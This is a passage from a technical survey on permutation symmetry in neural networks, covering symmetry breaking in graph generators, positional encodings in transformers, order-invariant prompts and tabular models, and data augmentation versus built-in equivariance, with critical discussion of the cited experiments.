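SwinGNN's enormous advantage on grids can't come from broken symmetry alone, because PPGN with node numbers also lacks the symmetry. Much of the advantage comes from the training method. When Yan and colleagues kept the architecture but replaced their diffusion framework with an older one, the error on grid degrees rose about 15,000-fold.

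These statistics also don't penalise copying, so a model that returned only training graphs would score about as well as the training set does against the test set.

The results on molecules are mixed. On QM9, a dataset of molecules with at most nine heavy atoms, 99.97% of the molecules produced by the best version of SwinGNN were valid, compared with 95.43% for DiGress. On ZINC250k, which has larger molecules, SwinGNN's best validity was 93.34%, below the 97.35% of GDSS, an equivariant diffusion model. But SwinGNN's molecules were much closer to the real distribution by a standard chemical measure, at a distance of 1.99 compared with 11.40 for GDSS. Two older non-equivariant generators, GraphAF and GraphDF, produced fewer valid molecules on QM9 than either DiGress or GDSS, which are both equivariant.

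### Adjusting how much the node order matters

Honoré, Carballo-Castro and colleagues (2026) measured copying directly in *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching*. They started from DeFoG, an equivariant generator based on discrete flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training replaces a graph's entries with random values, each independently, and the network learns to predict the original entries.

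Standard DeFoG gives the network random-walk encodings, which preserve equivariance. Honoré and colleagues replaced these with sines and cosines of each node's number, which break it.

They adjusted the effect of these codes in two ways. The first was a parameter λ in the code for node i,

pᵢ(λ) = λp̄ + (pᵢ − p̄),

where p̄ is the average code over all nodes. The first term is the same for every node and so breaks no symmetry. The second term distinguishes the nodes. Raising λ makes the distinguishing part smaller relative to the common part, but doesn't shrink it in absolute terms. A network could in principle subtract the common part and recover the order at any λ, so λ changes how easily the network can use the order without removing the information.

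Honoré and colleagues also tried dividing the whole code by λ, which does shrink the differences between nodes. They give conflicting accounts of the effect, reporting that copying began later than with the original codes in one comparison and earlier in another.

The second control was to randomly renumber the nodes of the training graphs every χ epochs (passes through the training data). Without renumbering, a training graph always appears as the same matrix, and the network can learn that an edge between nodes 3 and 7 goes with an edge between nodes 5 and 12. Such patterns can identify a single training graph. Frequent renumbering makes them useless and pushes the network towards the average over all orderings, which is equivariant.

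They scored the generated graphs on three measures:

- Validity is the share of graphs with the required structure. For a dataset of planar graphs, for example, a valid graph is one that can lie flat without crossing edges.
- Uniqueness is the share of valid graphs that differ from the other generated graphs, even after renumbering.
- Novelty is the share of valid graphs that don't appear in the training set.

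The overall score, VUN, combines all three. A model that perfectly copies its training graphs has a validity of 1 but a novelty of 0, so its VUN is 0.

### Faster training, then copies

The main experiments used stochastic block model graphs, which are random graphs with more edges inside communities than between them. The sinusoidal codes raised validity early in training, but uniqueness and novelty then collapsed as the model began to repeat itself and reproduce training graphs. The equivariant baseline learned more slowly but kept uniqueness and novelty higher.

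Raising λ and renumbering the graphs every ten epochs each delayed the collapse, but they also slowed learning, especially in combination. Tripling the dataset in advance with renumbered copies did not help.

Renumbering rarely at first and then increasingly often gave the best results. Even after novelty and uniqueness had begun to fall, they recovered if the renumbering became frequent enough. Switching abruptly to frequent renumbering sharply reduced performance, a problem that a gradual increase largely avoided. This schedule leaves the codes in place, so the final model is at best approximately equivariant, unlike the exactly equivariant network that Michaeli and colleagues deploy.

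The table gives each setting's best score at any point in training. The structure ratio compares several statistics of the generated graphs with those of real ones, and its ideal value is 1.

| Node codes | Renumbering | VUN | Structure ratio | Epoch of best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinusoidal, λ = 3 | Increasingly often | 0.975 | 1.25 | 9,000 |
| Sinusoidal, λ = 1 | Never | 0.925 | 2.01 | 4,000 |
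| Sinusoidal, λ = 3 | Every 5 epochs | 0.925 | 3.16 | 10,000 |
| Sinusoidal, λ = 5 | Never | 0.900 | 2.36 | 6,000 |
| Random-walk (equivariant baseline) | Never | 0.900 | 2.24 | 21,000 |
| Sinusoidal, λ = 1 | Every 10 epochs | 0.850 | 1.63 | 12,000 |

Each epoch was also slightly faster with sinusoidal codes, which don't have to be computed from the edges. At the reported speeds, the baseline took about 33 hours to reach its best score, the best setting took about 12.5 hours, and the setting that peaked at epoch 4,000 took under 6 hours.

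### How much the scores can support

All six scores are multiples of 1/40, which suggests that each was computed from 40 generated graphs, the number Honoré and colleagues state for their other datasets. If so, the best setting produced 39 successful graphs and the baseline 36. Chance alone would split the five failures between the two models at least this unevenly about 36% of the time.

The way Honoré and colleagues chose checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. Each score is the maximum over a whole training run, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a model is. The sinusoidal method also had more chances to score well, because they tried many combinations of λ and χ but had only one baseline. A fairer test would choose the setting and stopping point on one set of samples, then score a larger, fresh set. However, the best setting also had a lower structure ratio,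 which gives its lead some further support.

The headline claim of better performance with 19% of the training epochs compares the symmetry-breaking model at epoch 4,000 with the baseline at epoch 21,000. The model scored 0.925, better than the baseline by one graph in 40. It used the strongest symmetry breaking and no renumbering, the combination most prone to early copying, so anyone using this setting would have to stop training at the right time. The best score, 0.975, took 43% of the baseline's epochs.

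The difference in training speed is larger, and so more convincing, than the difference in final quality. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the sinusoidal codes replaced encodings that carried information about the graph's structure. Adding node numbers while keeping the random-walk encodings would be a better test.

The benefit also didn't carry over to the four other datasets. Honoré and colleagues call the improvements on planar graphs and trees "less pronounced", but in their detailed results the method failed on both. On planar graphs, novelty and uniqueness began to fall just as validity approached its peak, so the overall score was low or even zero at every λ they tried. On trees, novelty and uniqueness collapsed before the model learned to produce valid graphs. On two kinds of random graph, the sinusoidal codes matched a baseline that was already close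 to the maximum score.

Honoré and colleagues suggest that planar graphs and trees need structural encodings because a strict topological rule defines them. For example, adding an edge to a tree always creates a cycle, so the graph is no longer a tree, while a block-model graph usually remains plausible with an extra edge. This explanation is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

### Why an equivariant denoiser can't copy a molecule in one step

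The case for breaking symmetry is much stronger when the model generates one graph from a related one. In retrosynthesis, the input is a molecule that a chemist wants to make, called the product, and the output is a set of reactants that would produce it. Most of the product's atoms and bonds are also in the reactants, so a good model should be able to copy most of its input.

*Equivariant Denoisers Cannot Copy Graphs* (Laabid, Rissanen et al., 2025) studies the simplest version of this task, in which the output should be identical to the input. In the paper's diffusion model, noise gradually erases atoms and bonds until everything is blank. Let X be the noisy graph, Y the given molecule and D(X, Y) the denoiser's prediction. When X is entirely blank, every permutation leaves it unchanged. If the denoiser is equivariant, every permutation must also leave D(X, Y) unchanged, as in the ring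 of four nodes. It must therefore predict the same probabilities for every atom and the same probabilities for every bond.

Training determines what those probabilities are. If a fraction ŷ_k of the atoms in Y have type k and the denoiser gives each atom probability q_k of being that type, the average loss per atom is

−Σ ŷ_k log q_k.

This is smallest when q_k = ŷ_k, so the best possible equivariant denoiser only outputs how common each type of atom and bond is in the given molecule. Laabid and colleagues prove the same result for any order-free noise that contains no information about the target, including noise that gives different nodes different values.

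Ignoring hydrogen, ethanol has two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, with one bond between the carbons and another between a carbon and the oxygen. Given a blank graph, the best equivariant denoiser assigns each atom a 2/3 chance of being carbon and each pair of atoms a 2/3 chance of having a bond. If the model draws all the atoms and bonds at once from these probabilities, it produces ethanol only about 13% of the time. For a molecule of 20 atoms, the chance is practically zero.

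Generating in many small steps can overcome this problem. After the model randomly makes one atom oxygen, the graph is no longer completely symmetric, and the next step can take that atom into account. Laabid and colleagues prove that, for atoms without bonds, the best denoiser then predicts the frequencies of the atoms it has yet to place. If it fills in ethanol one atom at a time, it always ends up with two carbons and one oxygen. The title of their paper is therefore too strong for a process with unlimited steps, but a model that relies on these random choices needs many steps to produce what it could simply copy. The probabilistic method of Lawrence and colleagues also uses randomness to break symmetry.

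### Telling the model which atoms correspond

The solution that Laabid and colleagues propose is to give the denoiser a matrix M that records which atom in the reactants corresponds to which atom in the product. They require

D(RX, QY, RMQᵀ) = R D(X, Y, M)

for all permutations R and Q. Reactants and product can each have their atoms renumbered in any way, as long as the matrix of correspondences changes to match. They call this aligned permutation equivariance.

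All the passive symmetry remains, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the atoms are numbered. The model loses only equivariance to reordering the reactants while the product and the correspondences stay fixed. Even then, by the stabiliser argument, it is still equivariant to permutations R with RM = M, which reorder only reactant atoms with no counterpart in the product.

Training requires reactions with known correspondences. When the model generates reactants for a new product, no such information exists, but the user can simply assign each product atom to any blank reactant atom. A different assignment only renumbers the output, because the joint symmetry gives

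p(RX | Y, RM) = p(X | Y, M).

The codes in this method mark correspondences between two graphs, so they don't depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms. The network therefore can't use that arbitrary order to memorise training examples, as it can with sinusoidal codes.

### Results on retrosynthesis

Laabid and colleagues used USPTO-50k, a dataset of about 50,000 reactions from patents, to compare three ways of supplying the correspondences. Matched encodings attach the same vector to a product atom and its counterpart in the reactants. A skip connection adds the product's atoms and bonds directly to the denoiser's final scores, with a learned weight. Input alignment places the product's features beside those of the corresponding reactant atoms before they enter the network.

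For each product, the model generated 100 sets of reactants and ranked the distinct ones. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of products whose recorded reactants ranked first, and top-10 accuracy is the percentage whose recorded reactants ranked in the top ten.

| Denoiser | Top-1 | Top-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivariant, no alignment | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Input alignment | 44.1 | 78.7 |
| Matched encodings | 49.0 | 81.8 |
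| Matched encodings and skip connection | 54.7 | 81.1 |

The skip connection improved the model's first choice but not its top ten. It also did little by itself: in shorter training runs scored on 512 test reactions, a model with only the skip connection reached 9.8%, against 49.2% for one that also had matched encodings. With the skip connection alone, the network can copy the product at the end but lacks the correspondences while it computes what to change.

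Another of these shorter runs shows that the benefit comes from the matching. The main encodings were eigenvectors of the product's Laplacian, which also contain information about the product's structure. Replacing them with random vectors, still matched between the two graphs, lowered top-1 accuracy only from 46.1% to 45.5%, a difference of three reactions.

The aligned model also needed far fewer steps, as the theory predicts. On part of the validation set, its top-1 accuracy was close to 50% with five steps, while the equivariant model's accuracy was near zero with ten.

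Laabid and colleagues chose their checkpoints using validation data rather than test scores. They used ten generation steps for this, and the equivariant model barely works with so few. Its 4.1% may therefore understate what it could achieve, though that choice could hardly explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

Alignment made an ordinary diffusion model competitive with specialised methods, though not the best on every measure. Its top-1 accuracy exceeded the 53.7% reached by the best listed method that was trained only on this dataset and scored in the same way. Two methods with additional pretraining reached 56.3% and 62.0%. LocalRetro, which uses templates of known reactions, had a lower top-1 accuracy than the aligned model, at 52.6%, but a top-10 accuracy of 90.6%.

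The correspondences in the training data don't have to be perfect. In a small graph-copying experiment, Laabid and colleagues swapped the correspondences of randomly chosen pairs of nodes. A few swaps did little harm, but performance fell as the number of swaps grew.

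## Why do transformers break permutation symmetry, and when is that a mistake?

Word order is part of a sentence's meaning, unlike the order of the nodes in the last two sections' graphs, which was arbitrary. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and self-attention with no information about position would treat them as the same set. A language model therefore has to break permutation symmetry. Breaking it is a mistake when part of the input has no meaningful order, such as a list of answer options or the columns of a table, because reordering that part can then change the model's answer.

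Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer encoder, every token can attend to every other. Xu and colleagues prove that shuffling the token vectors as they enter an encoder and unshuffling them as they leave does not change the weights that training produces. Information about order must therefore come from the vectors themselves or from restrictions on which tokens can attend to which.

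### The causal mask reveals order by itself

Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The causal mask hides later tokens to keep the answer out of the input, but this also breaks permutation symmetry. The token in position k can attend to exactly k tokens, including itself. Any permutation that leaves the mask unchanged must preserve these counts, and because they are all different, only the identity does. By the stabiliser argument, the mask alone removes every guarantee of permutation symmetry.

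The effect takes two layers to reach the last token. Suppose each layer replaces each number with the average of that number and all the ones before it, which is causal attention with equal weights.

| Input | After one layer | After two layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5, 11 | 2, 3.5, 6 | 2, 2.75, 3.83 |
| 11, 2, 5 | 11, 6.5, 6 | 11, 8.75, 7.83 |

After one layer, the last entry is 6 in both cases, because an average ignores order. After two layers the last entries differ, because the second layer averages results that already depend on order.

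Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that causal models with no positional encodings were competitive with standard ones across several datasets, model sizes and sequence lengths. The researchers could also read a token's approximate position from the models' internal states. They conjecture that the models estimate how many tokens come before each one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this could not have worked with non-causal attention.

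A causal mask is still a poor substitute for a full positional encoding. In the example, the last output after two layers gives the three inputs weights of 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, because the first number enters every first-layer average and the last enters only one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found a similar bias toward the beginning in trained models. When the training data favoured particular positions, models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour either end of the sequence, while models with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end.

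This seems to conflict with a 2023 proof that the first layer of a causal transformer can recover exact positions without position encodings. For example, if every text starts with the same special token, attending equally to all tokens up to position i gives that first token a weight of 1/i, which identifies i. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

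*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) explains why transformers might be harder to train without positional encodings. If all the tokens in a sequence are identical, a model without encodings produces the same output at every position, and the weights that control attention receive no training signal. Real tokens differ, but their vectors are nearly identical at the start of training because they are initialized to small random numbers. Gelberg and colleagues prove that attention therefore starts out almost uniform and that its bias toward particular positions can grow only slowly. In their experiments, models without encodings had a higher loss throughout training than models with them.

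### Inputs longer than any in training

Positional encodings speed up training but can fail on inputs longer than those in the training data. Language models usually use rotary positional embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score between a query at position i and a key at position j then depends on their contents and the offset j − i.

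Different pairs rotate at different speeds. With 64 numbers per query and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, while the slowest needs about 47,000 tokens for a full turn. In training on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most about 31 degrees between two tokens. In a text twice as long, it can turn by 63 degrees, which is further than it ever turned in training.

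A common remedy is to slow the rotations so that the angles stay within the range seen in training. Gelberg and colleagues argue that this can't work without further training, because attention heads that match tokens by content mainly use the slow pairs, and slowing those pairs distorts their matches at long distances. YaRN, a popular method of this kind, kept next-token prediction stable on longer texts but failed to retrieve information far from the question, much as if the text had been cut to the training length.

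Their alternative, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes RoPE, and then briefly continues training at the original length. They compared it with other designs using models of half a billion parameters, each trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model was trained on the last 2 billion of those tokens after the removal, so it had no extra training. It matched the RoPE model's loss on texts of ordinary length. The table gives the percentage of successful retrievals from texts twice as long as those in training. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance instead of using rotations.

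| Model | Items for several keys | Item for one key | All items for one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No encodings | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Layers with and without RoPE | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks but still failed more than half the time. The model that never had positional encodings beat both rescaled versions of RoPE on two of the three. That fits a 2023 finding that models without encodings handle longer inputs better, though Raschka cautions that those experiments used models of only about 100 million parameters.

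Gelberg and colleagues also removed RoPE from existing models. A 360-million-parameter SmolLM, originally trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its ordinary performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. It then retrieved a hidden fact from long inputs 74.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% using the rescaling method YaRN. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, removing RoPE raised the average score on three long-text tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while the best rescaling method reached 21.9. These comparisons favour DroPE somewhat, because its models had billions of tokens of extra training and the rescaled ones had none, so the half-billion-parameter experiment is better evidence.

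DroPE resembles the method of Michaeli and colleagues, who shrink an encoding to zero during training to recover a strictly equivariant network. But a language model isn't equivariant after DroPE, because it still has its causal mask. Removing the encodings makes the model depend less on exact distances, but it still depends on word order.

### Mixing layers with and without encodings

Many recent models use position encodings in only some layers. Typically, local layers use RoPE and let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, while global layers attend to the whole text and use no position encoding (NoPE).

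Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the global layers can still tell near from far. Suppose a local layer averages unrelated token vectors over a window of w tokens. Two outputs d places apart share w − d of the tokens they average, so their similarity is about 1 − d/w, falling to zero once the windows no longer overlap. A global layer can use this similarity as a measure of distance. If the averaging layer instead covers the whole text so far, the similarity at place i is about

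√((i − d + 1)/(i + 1)).

For tokens ten positions apart, this is 0.95 at position 100 and 0.995 at position 1,000, so the signal fades as the text grows. With a 64-token window, it is 0.84 regardless of position.

The calculation describes an untrained network, but Dawes and colleagues found that training strengthened the pattern in models with up to 350 million parameters. Smaller windows gave a stronger pattern and a lower loss. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the stronger distance signal caused the lower loss.

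Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, tested such mixtures in models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Mixing RoPE with NoPE gave a lower loss than RoPE alone, even on texts of ordinary length. A ratio of three parts RoPE to one part NoPE was best in most cases, both within the training length and beyond it, and using more NoPE worsened performance on long inputs.

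For long inputs, they limited the RoPE layers to the nearest 4,096 tokens and multiplied the attention scores of the NoPE layers by log(n)/log(4,096), where n is the length of the text. The multiplication keeps a relevant token from losing too much attention to irrelevant ones as the text gets longer. Suppose one token scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Among 4,096 tokens it receives 84% of the attention, but among 65,536 only 25%. Multiplying the scores by 4/3, the factor for that length, raises its share to 90%.

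This treatment clearly outperformed rescaled RoPE. Gelberg and colleagues got weaker results from their mixed model, but they trained different models and may have treated the layers differently at test time, so we can't tell from these two studies whether mixing is better or worse than DroPE. A model that performs well beyond its training length also may not be the best one after training on long texts. When Liu and colleagues continued training at 32,000 tokens, the mixtures with 128-token windows lost their lead to mixtures with linear attention, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token.

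Raschka, in *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, lists the layer designs of over a hundred models. These are some of the open-weight ones that mix the two kinds of layer:

| Model | Release | Parameters | Layers with RoPE | Layers without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | June 2025 | 3 billion | 27 | 9 |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion | 45 | 15 |
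| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | 3.35 billion | 27 | 9 |
| North Mini Code | June 2026 | 30 billion | 36 | 13 |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 39 | 13 |
| Kolibri-1 | October 2026 | 78 billion | 40 | 10 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 46 | 16 |

Most are close to the three-to-one ratio that Liu and colleagues found best. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, has no positional encodings at all. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it is the first near-frontier model he knows of with this design. However, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention that processes tokens in sequence, so the computation still depends on token order. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps those 69 layers. None of these designs restores permutation symmetry, and none should for ordinary text, because word order affects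 meaning.

### Lists inside a prompt

A prompt can also contain a list whose order shouldn't matter, such as multiple-choice options, a set of facts, or retrieved documents. The model still processes the list as a sequence. Each item can attend to the items before it but not to those after it, and each is at a different distance from the answer. The mask tends to favour early items, while RoPE and local layers can favour recent ones.

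The YaRN result shows that the order of retrieved documents can determine whether a model can answer a question. If a prompt is twice as long as the training texts, a model that effectively uses only the second half of the prompt will find an answer in the last document but miss the same answer in the first.

Whether breaking permutation symmetry is a mistake depends on where the order came from. If a search engine sorted the documents by relevance, their order is information. If someone always lists facts alphabetically, the order is a convention, and a model that relies on it will fail when the convention changes. If the order is random, it is noise. When the order is information, one can attach it to the items, for instance by giving each document its relevance score. The model can then treat the documents as a set without losing the ranking.

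Set-LLM, the language model for prompts that contain a set, shows how to make a transformer's answer exactly independent of the order. Such a design has three parts:

1. The position numbers start again at the same value for every item.
2. A token inside an item can attend to the text before the list and to earlier tokens of its own item, but not to other items.
3. The text after the list can attend to all the items, and its position numbers start after the longest one.

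Reordering whole items then does not change the mask or the distance between any two tokens. By the stabiliser argument, each item's state moves with the item, and the text after the list, including the answer, stays the same.

This can save computation. Twenty documents of 500 tokens need about 50 million attention scores under an ordinary causal mask and 2.5 million under the restricted one. However, the model can't use one item to interpret another. If the list contains "Anna works for Brill" and "Brill is based in Leiden", a model with a causal mask can combine the two facts while processing the later one. With the restricted mask, it can combine them only in the text after the list. An option such as "both of the above" loses its meaning, which is appropriate because it makes sense only in a fixed order. Letting all the items attend to one another in both directions would also preserve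 the symmetry, but would take about twice the computation of a causal mask. Both approaches give several tokens the same position, which doesn't happen when a model is pretrained on ordinary text, so a pretrained model may need further training to keep its accuracy.

Another option is to average the model's answers over different input orders, without changing the model. This is feasible for four answer options, which have 24 orders, but not for 20 documents, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Averaging over only the four rotations of four options puts each option in each position once. Rotating the list then leaves the average unchanged, but swapping two options can still change it.

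Answer options usually carry letters, and reassigning those letters is a separate symmetry from reordering the options. The restricted mask makes the answer independent of the order in which the lettered options appear. It doesn't remove a bias toward the letter A, because each option keeps its letter when it moves. To remove that bias, the model would also have to be equivariant to a change of letters. The numbering of classes in a table raises the same problem.

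### Rows, columns and class labels

A tabular foundation model takes a table with labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without training on that table. It learned to do this beforehand from many other datasets, which were artificial for TabPFN. The order of the rows, the order of the columns and the numbering of the classes are all arbitrary.

The order of a table's rows carries no information if the rows are independent samples, and the original TabPFN ignores it. It turns each row into one token, adds no positional encoding, and lets every row attend to the labelled rows. Sorting the rows by date would make their order informative, but a date column could hold that information instead.

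Column order in a table is usually a convention. The original TabPFN depends on it because each column has its own weights in the layer that turns a row into a token. TabPFNv2 instead makes every cell a token and alternates between attention along rows and attention along columns. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) describes two advantages of this design. The alternating attention treats both rows and columns as unordered, and its compute for N rows and M columns grows as NM² + N²M instead of (NM)². For 1,000 rows and 20 columns, that is about 20 million attention scores instead of 400 million.

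*EquiTabPFN* credits alternating attention with making TabPFNv2's predictions independent of column order, but the released model does depend on that order. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the asymmetry to a learned positional vector that TabPFNv2 adds to each group of columns. Of two other tabular models, TabICLv2 applies RoPE along the columns, while Mitra uses no positional encodings and is exactly independent of column order.

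These position signals have little effect on ordinary data. When Biloš and colleagues set TabPFNv2's positional weights to zero, its accuracy on their benchmark of 49 datasets stayed the same. Removing RoPE from TabICLv2 left its accuracy essentially unchanged too. Unmodified, TabPFNv2 scored 85.4%, Mitra 86.0% and TabICLv2 86.4%, so Mitra's built-in symmetry hasn't visibly hurt its accuracy.

The edit to TabPFNv2 guarantees less than full symmetry because the model processes columns in pairs. Its predictions no longer change when the two columns in a pair are swapped or when whole pairs are reordered. For 20 columns, this covers about 3.7 billion of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The edit to TabICLv2 guarantees exact symmetry only for cyclic shifts of the columns.

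Designers had a reason to add column positions, which let a network distinguish columns with identical summaries. Suppose a table has two columns of zeros and ones, each half zeros, and the label equals the first column. A network that summarises each column before using the labels produces the same summary for both. If it also treats columns as unordered, it gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, although their labels differ, and no later layer can separate them. Here again, the output inherits the symmetry of the input. Biloš and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind but find that the released models avoid the problem in practice. Column positions may therefore be worth keeping for unusual tables, even though removing them does not reduce performance on the benchmark. Giving the column summaries access to the labels would also solve the example, without using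 column order.

### Class numbering and averaging

Numbering "red" as class 1 and "blue" as class 2 is arbitrary, but the order of classes such as low, medium and high is information. None of the classification models that Biloš and colleagues examined is independent of class numbering by construction. The original TabPFN has separate input weights and a separate output for each class number. In a test in *EquiTabPFN* with nine training points on a square grid, each in its own class, renumbering the classes visibly moved TabPFN's decision boundaries.

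TabPFN reduces this dependence by averaging predictions over several orders. *EquiTabPFN* proves that averaging over all class numberings can't increase the expected loss if the numberings are equally likely and the loss is convex, meaning the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss of the individual predictions. This extends the earlier result for squared error to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The same reasoning applies to column order.

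Lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 for three orders of the same table. Two of the three predictions are right, and their average cross-entropy is 1.22. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.37, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.99 but makes the prediction wrong.

Averaging over every ordering of ten classes takes 3,628,800 runs of the model, so people use far fewer. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), which predicts several target columns at once, averages its predictions over up to 32 versions of each table, made by rotating the columns and class numbers and transforming the values. This gave a consistent but marginal improvement, some of which may come from transforming the values. The small gain fits the finding by Biloš and colleagues that trained models have largely learned to ignore arbitrary order.

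*EquiTabPFN* builds the symmetry into the network instead. Each row gets one token for its features and one for every class, and all the class tokens use the same weights. Attention runs between the tokens within a row and between rows. With ten classes, a row needs 11 tokens instead of one, which takes much less computation than millions of runs. The model can also handle more classes than it was trained on, because no weight is tied to a particular class number. The paper describes its benchmark performance as competitive, so the clearest gains are consistency and flexibility rather than a large increase in accuracy.

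## Can data augmentation or scale replace built-in equivariance?

Data augmentation can match built-in equivariance on test data that resemble the training data, if training repeats each example often enough. It doesn't make a single network exactly equivariant, and it can lower accuracy when the orientation or order of the data helps predict the answer. In the one study below that compared equivariant and non-equivariant networks over a wide range of compute, more compute did not eliminate the equivariant networks' advantage. Most of this evidence concerns rotations. The case for augmentation is weaker for permutations, because pooling and attention provide exact equivariance with almost no extra computation.

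To augment a dataset, one transforms each example at random every time training reaches it. With permutations, a list X with labels Y becomes PX with labels PY, where P is a fresh random permutation. A single label for the whole list stays as it is. On average, the network then minimises

(1/N!) Σ_P loss(f(PX), PY).

If this loss reaches zero, f(PX) = PY = P f(X) for every training list X, so the network is equivariant on those lists. Nothing forces it to be equivariant on other lists, except in the case of least squares, as already noted.

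### Why an average of networks can be equivariant when each one is not

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) proves that augmentation guarantees exact equivariance for an ensemble, meaning the average prediction of many networks trained from different random starting weights. This holds at every training step and for networks of any width. Gerken and Kessel had earlier proved a version for infinitely wide networks.

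The proof builds on the symmetry of training that makes a fully connected network learn equally well from shuffled pixels. Reordering the input has the same effect as rearranging the weights:

f_W(PX) = P f_W′(X),

where W′ is a rearranged copy of W. The augmented loss is the same for both, so, as with the pixels, W and W′ stay equally likely throughout training if they start that way. Averaging both sides over all starting points then shows that the mean prediction is equivariant.

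A single network has only one W. One training run might produce a network that relies slightly too much on the first item, and an equally likely run might produce one that relies slightly too much on the second. These errors cancel in the average but remain in each network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the average is equivariant even before training, when the networks are useless.

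The result holds under three conditions. First, the starting weights must have a symmetric distribution, as independent Gaussian weights do. Second, rearranging the weights must give another network that the architecture allows. This is true of fully connected layers, but generally not of a convolution that slides along a list, because it ties weights according to which items are neighbours. Third, the fixed parts of the network, such as its activation functions, must be equivariant, so the theorem does not cover a transformer with a causal mask. The theorem also covers random augmentation, so training does not have to go through all N! orders.

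Nordenfors and Flinth tested the theorem with 90-degree rotations, using 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. They counted how many of an image's four orientations received the same prediction as the original. The ensemble averaged 3.97 on test digits and 3.89 on photographs, which are unlike the training data. Networks with asymmetric filters, which violate the theorem's conditions, averaged 3.91 and 3.66. The theory doesn't explain why they still came so close to invariance.

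The result is exact only for an infinite ensemble. With K independent networks, the remaining asymmetry should shrink roughly as 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many networks. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), Nordenfors and Flinth extend their theory to show that combining augmentation with regularisation, an extra term in the training objective, can make the trained model equivariant.

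### What augmentation was worth in image models

Work on image classifiers made built-in symmetry look less important than people had assumed. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) measured how many additional real images would raise accuracy as much as augmentation did. With 50,000 training images, a varied mix of crops, flips, distortions and colour changes was worth about 100,000 more real images. Its value fell quickly as the dataset grew, because the altered images don't look like real ones. Mirror flips alone were worth less on smaller datasets, but according to the fitted curves they kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

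They also compared augmentation by random mirror flips with three kinds of network that are exactly invariant to mirroring. Augmentation gave better accuracy on small and medium datasets, and the invariant networks caught up as the data grew. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

One reason is that augmentation, besides teaching a symmetry, keeps the gradients noisy late in training, which steers the network towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Geiping and colleagues showed this benefit with a task where the network had to recognise which of ten images had been rotated. Random crops greatly improved accuracy, although no rotation can produce a cropped image. An equivariant network can also use such augmentations, so the comparison doesn't show that one has to choose between augmentation and equivariance. The symmetry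 in the comparison was also very small, since mirroring has two group members, while permuting ten items has 3.6 million.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the outputs of 410 trained image classifiers departed from equivariance under tiny shifts, rotations and shears. More accurate models were more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers, even though convolution is designed to respect shifts. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the departure from equivariance more than architectural changes designed to do so.

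On rotated handwritten digits, a large pretrained transformer with no built-in rotation symmetry had an error rate of 1.14% after further training, within the range of 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotations. But learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images unlike anything in the training set.

Much of this doesn't apply to permutations. Gruver and colleagues traced many of the errors to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a pixel grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal. Convolutional networks therefore weren't exactly equivariant, and the study compared two kinds of approximate symmetry. Permuting the rows of a matrix involves no interpolation, so a permutation-equivariant layer doesn't have this error. Their measure also can't be applied to permutations directly, because it requires arbitrarily small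 transformations and permutations are discrete.

### Scaling data and compute

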